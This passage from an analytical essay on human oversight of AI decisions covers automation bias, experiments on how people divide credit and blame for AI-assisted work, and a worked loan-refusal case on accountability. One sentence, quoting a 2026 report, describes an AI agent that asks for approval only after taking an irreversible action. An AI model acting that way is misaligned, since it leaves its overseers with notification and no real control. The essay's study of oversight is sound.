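So far the danger has been that reviewers accept too much. If an AI is more accurate than the person checking it, she can also do harm by rejecting too much. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI at a task, the two together beat both of them working alone, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Two tasks from the same set of experiments illustrate this, and the food-stamp questions fit the pattern:

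| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Food-stamp rules, with the best chatbots | 49% | 96–100% | 76% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, but later work has had similar results. Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers began to perform worse than their chatbots once the chatbots were about 80 per cent accurate. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap among doctors in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, which tested physicians with and without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per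 cent, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided doctors. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4.

Human review that reduces errors can start adding them when the AI system improves. Suppose software checks 1,000 claims for fraud and gets 100 wrong. An official catches 60 per cent of its errors but also overturns 5 per cent of its correct results. She fixes 60 mistakes and adds 45, which leaves 85 instead of 100. Now suppose the software improves and gets only 20 wrong. The same official fixes 12 mistakes and adds 49, which leaves 57. Claimants face fewer errors than before, but there would be only 20 if she approved every result.

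In general, review reduces errors only if the reviewer catches more mistakes than she introduces by overturning correct results. With the improved software, this official would have to overturn no more than about 1 per cent of correct results for review to reduce errors.

This counts every mistake equally, but wrongly stopping a poor family's income does more damage than paying one dishonest claimant for another month. An official who reviews only the flagged claims may therefore be worth having even if she increases the total number of errors. The software may also predict the wrong thing very accurately. The child protection score predicted foster care, but the social workers had to decide which families an investigation would help.

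Human control can also serve the other purposes that Crootof and colleagues list, such as stopping a system in an emergency or treating claimants with dignity, but neither requires a person to approve every case. In *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, an algorithm working alone made loans that earned 10.2 per cent more profit and defaulted 6.8 per cent less often than those made by human underwriters. A lender with results like these could reasonably let the algorithm decide ordinary applications and keep its staff for appeals and for borrowers who have more information to give.

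A reviewer may be acting sensibly when she follows a system that is more accurate than she is, even if she can't tell which of its answers are wrong. But her approval then adds nothing to the individual case. She has decided that the system is worth relying on, which she could decide once or leave to the manager who has the test results. To be accountable for each case, she needs some way to judge it separately.

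### What experiments leave out

Most experiments differ from real review in ways that could push the results in either direction. Dratsch and colleagues made the AI wrong in 30 per cent of the later mammograms, and the trial in Pakistan planted errors in half the cases. Good systems make mistakes less often, so a real reviewer may stop expecting errors. But she may also work with the same system for years and learn its weaknesses. Berger and colleagues found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

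People also change how they use a system over time. Judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits, according to a study cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The caseworkers also tried the chatbot in real offices for 14 weeks and tended to use it less as the trial went on, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

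Participants in experiments usually risk little by being wrong, whereas an official must meet targets and please a manager. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan had people act as loan officers for real loans of $10,000. Participants were more likely to override the AI when explanations revealed that it was penalising women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations. An employer can therefore give reviewers tools for catching discrimination but pay them in a way that discourages them from using those tools.

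Experimenters also know the right answer, because they chose the questions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proving someone was too deferential requires knowing what an unbiased decision would have been. In hiring, though, people may disagree about what would count as fair, and in a benefits case it may never become clear whether the claimant meant to deceive the office.

Better field data would settle part of the dispute. The most direct way to get it is to assign similar cases at random to the AI alone, people alone, or people with the AI. Su (2025) registered a trial of this kind for bank lending in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*. A lender would also have to approve a few applicants it would normally refuse, since it otherwise never learns whether they would have repaid. Where the law requires a human decision, an office could ask independent officials to decide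 a random sample of cases again from the full files, without seeing the software's answer.

The office would then need to know how many wrong outputs each reviewer corrected, and how many right ones she overturned, while working at her normal speed. As with the lenders that used SCHUFA's scores, a high rate of agreement with the AI would not show whether she was careless. Like Green, Walter (2023) wants human oversight to be tested, and argues in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW that nobody should rely on it if it fails to prevent harm.

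## How people and juries divide credit and blame

A caseworker who uses software to approve sixty files in a morning will get little credit if every decision is right, because the software did most of the work, but she may still get most of the blame if one is wrong. That would complicate basing accountability on authorship, because under that model both credit and blame should depend on how much a person contributed. Researchers have tested whether people assign credit and blame this way by describing AI-assisted work to members of the public and asking what each person involved deserves.

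### Why blame may be easier to earn than credit

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), argue that people who use generative AI can deserve full blame for bad results but only part of the credit for good ones. In traditional theories of responsibility, carelessness is enough for blame, even without intent to harm, while credit requires effort, talent or sacrifice. A student who hands in an exam paper that ChatGPT wrote deserves little credit, even if the paper is excellent. If the same student published medical advice from ChatGPT without checking it and a reader came to harm, the lack of effort would not excuse the student.

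Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect this to affect people's jobs. Workers may increasingly supervise systems that write texts or make recommendations. They would answer for the failures but could claim little credit for the successes. The article calls this an "achievement gap".

This is an argument about what people deserve, and the article has no data to support it. The asymmetry also exists outside AI. A manager who signs a colleague's excellent report earns no credit for writing it, but can deserve blame for signing a bad one unread. AI makes such cases more common because it lets people produce a great deal with little effort. Blame still depends on carelessness, so the argument doesn't justify blaming everyone who relied on a faulty system. Herbert, the hiring manager who had good reason to trust his biased software, would not deserve blame.

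### Robin's blog post

Some of the same researchers then tested how the public assigns credit and blame. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues surveyed 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each person read one story about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Depending on the version, the post was written by Robin without AI, by a standard language model such as ChatGPT, or by a personalised model trained further on Robin's own earlier writing. The post contained either useful information that helped many people or disinformation that harmed them. Participants rated the credit or blame Robin deserved from 0 to 100.

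The table compares the standard model with no AI. Bracketed figures give the size of each difference in standard deviations. Singapore is missing because a programming error spoiled the comparison there.

| Country | Credit for a helpful post | Blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 18.5 points lower (0.74) | 11.4 points higher (0.67) |
| United States | 24.7 points lower (0.96) | 5.5 points higher (0.33), not significant |
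| China | 11.8 points lower (0.59) | 3.1 points lower (0.20), not significant |

When Robin used the standard model, participants in all three countries gave Robin less credit but not significantly less blame, as the asymmetry claim predicts. In the United Kingdom, blame increased, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain. Participants also gave Robin more blame for harmful posts than credit for helpful ones, but Earp and colleagues warn that the two ratings used different scales. The same difference appeared when Robin used no AI, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

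Participants gave Robin about as much credit when the personalised model was used as when no AI was used, and some explained that the post drew on Robin's own work. The U.S. Copyright Office also gave Kris Kashtanova credit for a drawing fed into an image generator, but only for the parts clearly perceptible in the output. The participants seem to have been more generous, crediting Robin for writing the text the model learned from.

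Robin only skims the post in every version, so the experiment measures how much people blame careless users, not how much they would blame someone who checked the text properly and missed an error. One participant gave a reason that a court could have applied to a lawyer's brief: "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility".

### Calling an AI a tool or an agent

In 2018 a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* sold at Christie's for $432,500. The Paris art collective Obvious had made it with AI, apparently using code that a 19-year-old artist, Robbie Barrat, had put online. Obvious kept all the money. It had told reporters that an artificial intelligence "managed to create art". Epstein, Levine and colleagues used the case in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020) to study how people divide responsibility for such a picture.

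In the first experiment, people who saw the AI as more humanlike also held it more responsible, rating it 4.75 on average, compared with 3.03 from the others. That was only a correlation, so the second experiment, with about 320 people, varied how the story described the AI. Some participants read about a tool that an artist used, and others about an AI artist that acted for itself. They rated everyone's responsibility and divided a large award or fine among four parties: the artist who trained the system, the technologist who created the learning algorithm, the curator who selected the picture, and the crowd whose work the system had learned from.

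Describing the AI as an agent moved responsibility and money from the artist to the technologist. If the two groups were equal in size, the test statistics imply that the artist's responsibility fell by about 0.4 standard deviations and the artist's share of the money by about 0.6. Epstein and colleagues found no sign that this shift differed between awards and fines. This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the asymmetry claim, under which the artist should have lost credit but kept the blame. The experiment varied the description of the AI, not the artist's effort.

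The agent version also described the AI as acting independently, so participants may have reasonably concluded that the artist had done less. The experiment can't separate that inference from the effect of humanlike language. Either way, if a company advertises its software as an autonomous agent, the public may hold its engineers more responsible and its customers less.

The artist received the most responsibility and money under both descriptions, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd. The curator would get much less credit under copyright law, because picking one output from several is not usually enough to make someone an author.

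### When a helper reduces the author's responsibility

Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2024), in *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, found a pattern closer to what an authorship model predicts. They asked 602 people about someone who wrote a short novel with a low, medium or high degree of help from either a person or an AI. The more help the writer had, the lower participants rated the writer's authorship and responsibility. Whether the helper was a person or an AI made no difference to these ratings.

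This result conflicts with the asymmetry claim because responsibility fell along with authorship instead of staying the same, and because using AI had no special effect. But being responsible for a novel is mostly a matter of credit, whereas Robin's disinformation harmed people. People may judge responsibility by contribution when someone writes a novel, but more by carelessness when someone gets hurt. Testing this would require an experiment that varies both the amount of help and the harm.

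Participants gave an AI helper less authorship and responsibility than a human who gave the same level of support, but they did not give the writer more to make up the difference. If such ratings can be added together, which is doubtful, people think some responsibility disappears when a machine replaces a human helper. That would be a responsibility gap in public opinion, whether or not one really exists.

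### Doctors who accept or reject an AI's advice

Jurors judge people who made harmful decisions, so mock trials test blame more directly than questions about novels do. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited a representative sample of 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. Most of those excluded had misunderstood the story, in which a hospital's AI system recommends either the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 milligrams every three weeks, or an unusual one five times as high. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and her choice harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

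In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts rather than on juries. Higher ratings in the table mean participants thought the decision more reasonable.

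| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat study | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the usual dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give an unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give an unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected advice to give the usual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

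All four groups thought worst of the doctor who rejected advice to give the usual dose. In 2020 the gap in judgments between doctors who rejected and accepted that advice was 1.14 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. The gap was much smaller in the American repeat.

The results differ from what Price, Gerke and Cohen predicted from malpractice law, under which a doctor is safe if she gives the usual treatment. In the first study, participants were slightly harsher on a doctor who gave the usual dose against the AI's advice than on one who followed its advice to give an unusual dose. The repeat study found no significant difference between the two doctors in any group. So rejecting unusual advice may not protect a doctor as well as the law suggests.

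In two of the stories, the doctor gives an unusual dose and the patient comes to harm. The 2020 ratings were 5.09 when the doctor followed the AI's advice and 3.87 when she went against it. This fits the contribution view, because the doctor who went against the advice chose the dose herself. But participants may instead have treated the advice as evidence about which dose was best, and it is less reasonable to act against the evidence than with it. Neither study included a doctor without AI, so they don't show whether having the system raised or lowered the blame overall.

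Robin also relied on an AI but got no such leniency. The hospital's system had regulatory approval and its advice was a routine part of the patient's file, whereas Robin published text from a language model after a quick look. People may excuse someone for relying on AI if doing so seems to be part of careful work.

### Radiologists who missed what the AI found

How people judge a radiologist's mistake can depend on whether an AI made the same one. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had failed to see bleeding in a patient's brain. When AI wasn't mentioned, 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient. The share was 50 per cent when an AI had also missed the bleeding,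 and nearly 75 per cent when the AI had found it.

The radiologist's contribution to the mistake hardly changed, so a theory based on contribution cannot easily explain this. Participants probably took the AI's detection of the bleed as proof that a competent radiologist would have seen it. That inference is sensible if the AI seldom raises false alarms, but many useful systems raise a lot of them. Suppose software examines 1,000 scans, 20 of which show a bleed. It finds 19 of these but also flags 5 per cent of the healthy scans, so 49 of its 68 alarms are false. A radiologist who dismisses an alarm will usually be right, but only the patients whose bleeds she missed have a reason to sue.

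Telling people about the AI's errors made them more sympathetic to the radiologist. When both she and the AI had missed the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from half to a third once they learned how often scans the AI had cleared turned out to be abnormal. Bernstein thinks people otherwise tend to assume that AI is nearly perfect.

His team has since tested whether the way a radiologist works also matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports an experiment with 282 people. In both versions of the story they were given, according to the managed-care journal AJMC (2026), a radiologist wrongly rejected an AI's finding. She read the scan either once, with the AI's finding in front of her, or twice, first without the AI and then with it. Nearly 75 per cent of participants found that she had failed in her duty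 after the single reading, compared with 53 per cent after the double one.

The radiologist who read the scan twice did more independent work, and participants blamed her less for the same mistake. This suggests why credit and blame do not always rise together. Effort tends to increase a person's credit and reduce her blame, whereas causing a result can increase both.

AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference, although the radiologist in this case had disagreed with the AI. A hospital could adopt double readings to impress juries, and they might also improve diagnosis. But if the second reading never changes the first, it would protect the radiologist without helping the patient.

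### What public judgments can settle

Courts have issued few rulings on medical AI, so mock trials are among the best available guides to how juries will react. They can be useful even when a case settles, because lawyers base settlements partly on what they expect a jury would do. But mock trials give only rough estimates. Participants in the chemotherapy studies read a short story about one patient and heard no experts argue about whether the doctor should have trusted the AI. The studies also began with a patient who had already been harmed, so they don't measure how often following the AI would cause harm.

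The experiments can also show whether people are likely to accept a rule as fair. If the public agrees that Robin must answer for a post published in Robin's name, a law to that effect will probably face little resistance. But a popular rule can still be unjust, and Epstein and colleagues say that their findings do not show who should be accountable.

Some influences on these judgments are more reasonable than others. The AI's error rate helps show whether a radiologist was careless in rejecting its finding, so a juror who changes her mind after learning it is probably judging better. Calling the AI an "agent" is a poor reason to fine an artist less if the artist did the same work.

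Following jurors' instincts could also affect how doctors behave. If juries punish doctors for disagreeing with an AI more than for accepting its mistakes, a doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits has a reason to defer to the AI. Deferring would harm patients when her judgment is better than the AI's.

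## One loan refusal judged by every test

The following case is invented. In October 2026 a self-employed electrician called Nadia asks a British bank for an £8,000 loan to replace her van. The bank uses a model bought from a software company, which recommends refusing her. The reason shown on the screen is "insufficient income history", because her account shows only two months of earnings. She recently moved from another bank and attached three years of statements from her old account. A loan officer called Owen has the power to approve the loan anyway, but he confirms the refusal after forty seconds without opening the statements. The refusal is wrong, because Nadia could easily have afforded the loan and would have repaid it.

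Under the copyright test, Owen is not the author of this refusal, because he only approved it. Whoever decided that a short history should count against an applicant comes closest to being the author. If the model learned this from old loan data without anyone choosing it, the refusal may have no author.

Under the signature rule, Owen answers for the refusal because he adopted it. He also broke the promise a lawyer makes by signing, because he made no reasonable inquiry. Under the standard of care, he is at fault if a competent loan officer would have opened the statements. A competent officer probably would have, because the statements contained the information the model had flagged as missing. But if competent officers everywhere clear such files in under a minute, Owen may have met the standard.

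All three tests apply to Owen only by analogy. Copyright law doesn't cover loan decisions, Rule 11 covers court papers, and negligence law seldom compensates people for a refusal that cost them only money.

The senior managers regime does apply by law. The head of consumer lending answers for her department, but a regulator can penalise her only if the bank broke a rule and she failed to take reasonable steps. One mistaken refusal would probably not be enough. Owen is not a senior manager, but he also has duties. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that where the FCA's Consumer Duty applies, senior managers and other staff must "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers".

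British privacy law also applies, and what the bank owes Nadia depends on whether Owen's involvement was meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published draft guidance on this in March. Its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a significant effect of automated decision-making (ADM). The ICO expects reviewers to meet the usual conditions in every decision, such as having the authority to change the result and considering the relevant data. Owen had the authority but ignored the data. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a similar example from recruitment, in which a manager rejects a candidate with one click because of a low automated score, and the ICO does not count this as meaningful involvement.

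The refusal is therefore probably a solely automated decision, so the bank must explain it and let Nadia contest it. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a loan applicant might need to know what data the system used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. Nadia would then see that the model had considered only two months of income. If she asked for a human review, someone with the power to change the result would have to consider the statements, normally within a month. The guidance is not final. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described it as forthcoming on 13 November.

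On the fourth view, the bank should also compensate Nadia if, for example, she had to take a more expensive loan elsewhere. The law only partly supports this. The bank would be liable if it had discriminated against her, but a borrower usually has no claim over an honest mistake.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose Owen had earlier helped write the bank's lending criteria and told the software company to treat less than six months of income history as a serious warning. He would come much closer to being the refusal's author, because he would have determined the feature that made it wrong. He would also have contributed to the refusal of other applicants who had recently changed banks, even if he never saw their files. Under the standard of care, a court would have to judge his work on the criterion separately from his click on this application. A short history is a sensible warning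 sign, so Owen may have been competent when he wrote the criterion and careless when he applied it.

In privacy law, the effect of this change depends on how the system uses the criterion. The ICO does not count designing a system as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. But if a system only applies a simple rule set by a human, the ICO treats the decision as the human's. Its example is a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. If the model weighs Owen's criterion against many other factors, the refusal is still automated. If the criterion is a fixed cut-off, the bank could argue that Owen had decided Nadia's case before she applied, and that she has no right to the safeguards. That would be strange, because a fixed cut-off takes even less account of her circumstances than the model does.

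Now suppose Owen wrote no criteria but spent ten minutes improving the model's draft of the refusal letter. By analogy with copyright, he would be the author of his own sentences but not of the verdict, which is what harmed Nadia. The refusal would be just as automated as before, because his editing did not affect the result. He would be worse off under the standard of care, because he must have noticed "insufficient income history" when he put it into plain English, and the answer to it was in the same file.

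The case changes most if bank policy forbids officers to approve anyone the model has refused. Owen's click then only sends the letter. A competent colleague could not have approved the loan either, although she might have reported the problem. A strict signature rule would still make Owen answer for the refusal, which is unfair because he had to sign off on it or refuse to do his job. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly describes an AI agent's request for approval after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". Most of the blame would move to whoever adopted the policy, and the head of lending would have more to explain if a regulator investigated.

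Finally, suppose Owen is the head of consumer lending, the bank has told the regulators so, and he handled Nadia's file to cover for a sick colleague. His title does not increase his contribution to the refusal or make his review more meaningful. But he now answers for how the department handles all its refusals, including those he never saw. He may share this responsibility with the manager in charge of technology. As Addleshaw Goddard explains, the regulators have not required firms to appoint a senior manager specifically for AI, so in many firms attention is likely to fall on the chief of operations.

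The table shows who would be accountable in each version. The entries for the senior managers regime assume that the bank broke a rule and that the manager failed to take reasonable steps.

| Test | Original case | Owen wrote the criteria | Owen edited the reasons | Owen could not override | Bank named Owen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright test (by analogy) | Perhaps nobody | Owen, for the criterion | Owen, for the letter only | Perhaps nobody | Perhaps nobody |
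| Signature rule (by analogy) | Owen | Owen | Owen | Owen, though unfairly | Owen |
| Standard of care (by analogy) | Owen | Owen, at least for the click | Owen | Not Owen | Owen |
| Senior managers regime (by law) | Head of lending | Head of lending | Head of lending | Head of lending | Owen |
| Meaningful-involvement laws (by law) | Bank | Bank, unless the criterion is a fixed rule | Bank | Bank | Bank |
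| Firm liability (by law only in part) | Bank, perhaps also the software company | Bank | Bank, perhaps also the software company | Bank, perhaps also the software company | Bank, perhaps also the software company |

Accountability means something different in each row. The signature rule and the standard of care can put the blame on Owen, privacy law requires the bank to explain its decision to Nadia, and firm liability determines who pays.

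### Why an override rate does not prove control

A bank that wants to show that its officers control its decisions might report how often they override the model. This shows that they can override it, but gives very little evidence of whether they use that power well.

Suppose the model refuses 1,000 applicants, and 50 of the refusals are wrong. Officer A confirms all 1,000. Officer B overrides 50 at random. Since 5 per cent of the refusals are wrong, B on average corrects 2.5 of them and approves 47.5 people who should not have had a loan. Officer C reads the files before overriding 50, and 30 of those overrides are right.

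| Officer | Overrides | Wrong refusals left | Wrong approvals added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| C | 50 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

B and C have the same override rate, 5 per cent, but B makes more than twice as many errors. B also makes more errors than A, who has no effect on the outcomes. C overturns 60 per cent of the wrong refusals and only about 2 per cent of the right ones, whereas B overturns 5 per cent of each. The difference between an officer's two percentages is a better measure of control than the override rate, because it shows whether the officer's decisions depend on the model being wrong.

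A low override rate does not prove a lack of control either. An officer who overrode only ten refusals, all correctly, would leave 40 errors, the same as C. If a regulator demanded a minimum override rate, A could meet it by behaving like B, which would raise total errors from 50 to 95.

These totals treat the two kinds of error as equally bad. If approving someone who cannot repay is more than one and a half times as bad as refusing someone who can, even C does more harm than A. In that case, C has real control but approves too many applicants. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, takes account of this by calling for oversight that reduces the risks human intervention introduces as well as those from the AI.

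### Records that would tell the officers apart

The bank could tell B from C by waiting to see who repays, because most of the people B approved should not have had a loan. Article 172 of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), a European banking law, already requires something similar. In the version that applied in Britain in January 2024, banks must record when staff override a model's risk grade for a loan and who was responsible. They must also analyse how those loans performed, including separately for each person who overrode a grade. The rule covers the grading of loans rather than refusals themselves, and someone like Nadia has no loan to analyse. The analysis would therefore expose B but not the mistakes that A let through.

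Four other records would help:

- the officer's own verdict on the file, made before seeing the model's
- the time she spent on it and the documents she opened
- her reasons for agreeing or disagreeing, written at the time
- her results on planted errors, which are invented applications that the model refuses and a careful officer should approve.

A verdict recorded before the officer sees the model's score shows whether the score changed the officer's mind. This matters because people tend to anchor on a number once they have seen it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which showing people a score did not make their decisions more accurate and sometimes widened racial disparities.

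Time spent is weaker evidence. Forty seconds is too short to read three years of statements, but the ten minutes Owen spent on the letter would look like a thorough review. A log of opened documents is more useful. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) explains that reviewers need information the system does not consider, or they tend to rely on its output. Owen had such information but never looked at it.

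Owen's written reasons let an investigator check whether he treats similar applicants alike. He should write them as he makes each decision, just as Chinese courts expect artists to keep records while they work.

Planting errors would give the bank the quickest answer. If it planted ten errors, C would catch six on average and B would usually catch one or none. B would catch three or more in only about one test in a hundred, and C would catch fewer than three about as rarely. The bank would also have to check how many sound refusals each officer overturned, because someone who approved everybody would catch all ten errors. The planted cases should contain different kinds of mistake, because an officer who is good at spotting a short account history may still miss a mistyped income.

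The ICO, the British regulator, already asks for some of these records. In *Human review*, it expects organisations to log overrides, the reasons for them, and what reviewers considered in reaching their final decisions. A log of overrides alone would be empty for A and equally long for B and C. The ICO includes planted errors only as an option, through "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information. Its draft guidance adds that organisations should record how a human was involved in each decision, and that occasional spot checks are not enough. Neither document asks for the reviewer's verdict before she sees the output, or for a record of the time she spent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that evaluators measure that time, along with how many errors people detect and how well they intervene.

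If Owen's results look like B's, he may be careless, or he may have two hundred files to review each day and a screen that doesn't show the reasons for the system's output. The bank should therefore also record his working conditions. The ICO expects reviewers to have a manageable caseload, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends showing them the system's confidence, its limits and the main factors behind its output when they decide.

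Good results on planted errors would not clear Owen in Nadia's case either, because he never opened her statements. They would only make it harder to excuse him. Even C misses 20 of the 50 wrong refusals, so if Owen usually did as well as C and had read the statements, the refusal might be an honest mistake, which he would have to explain but might not deserve blame for.
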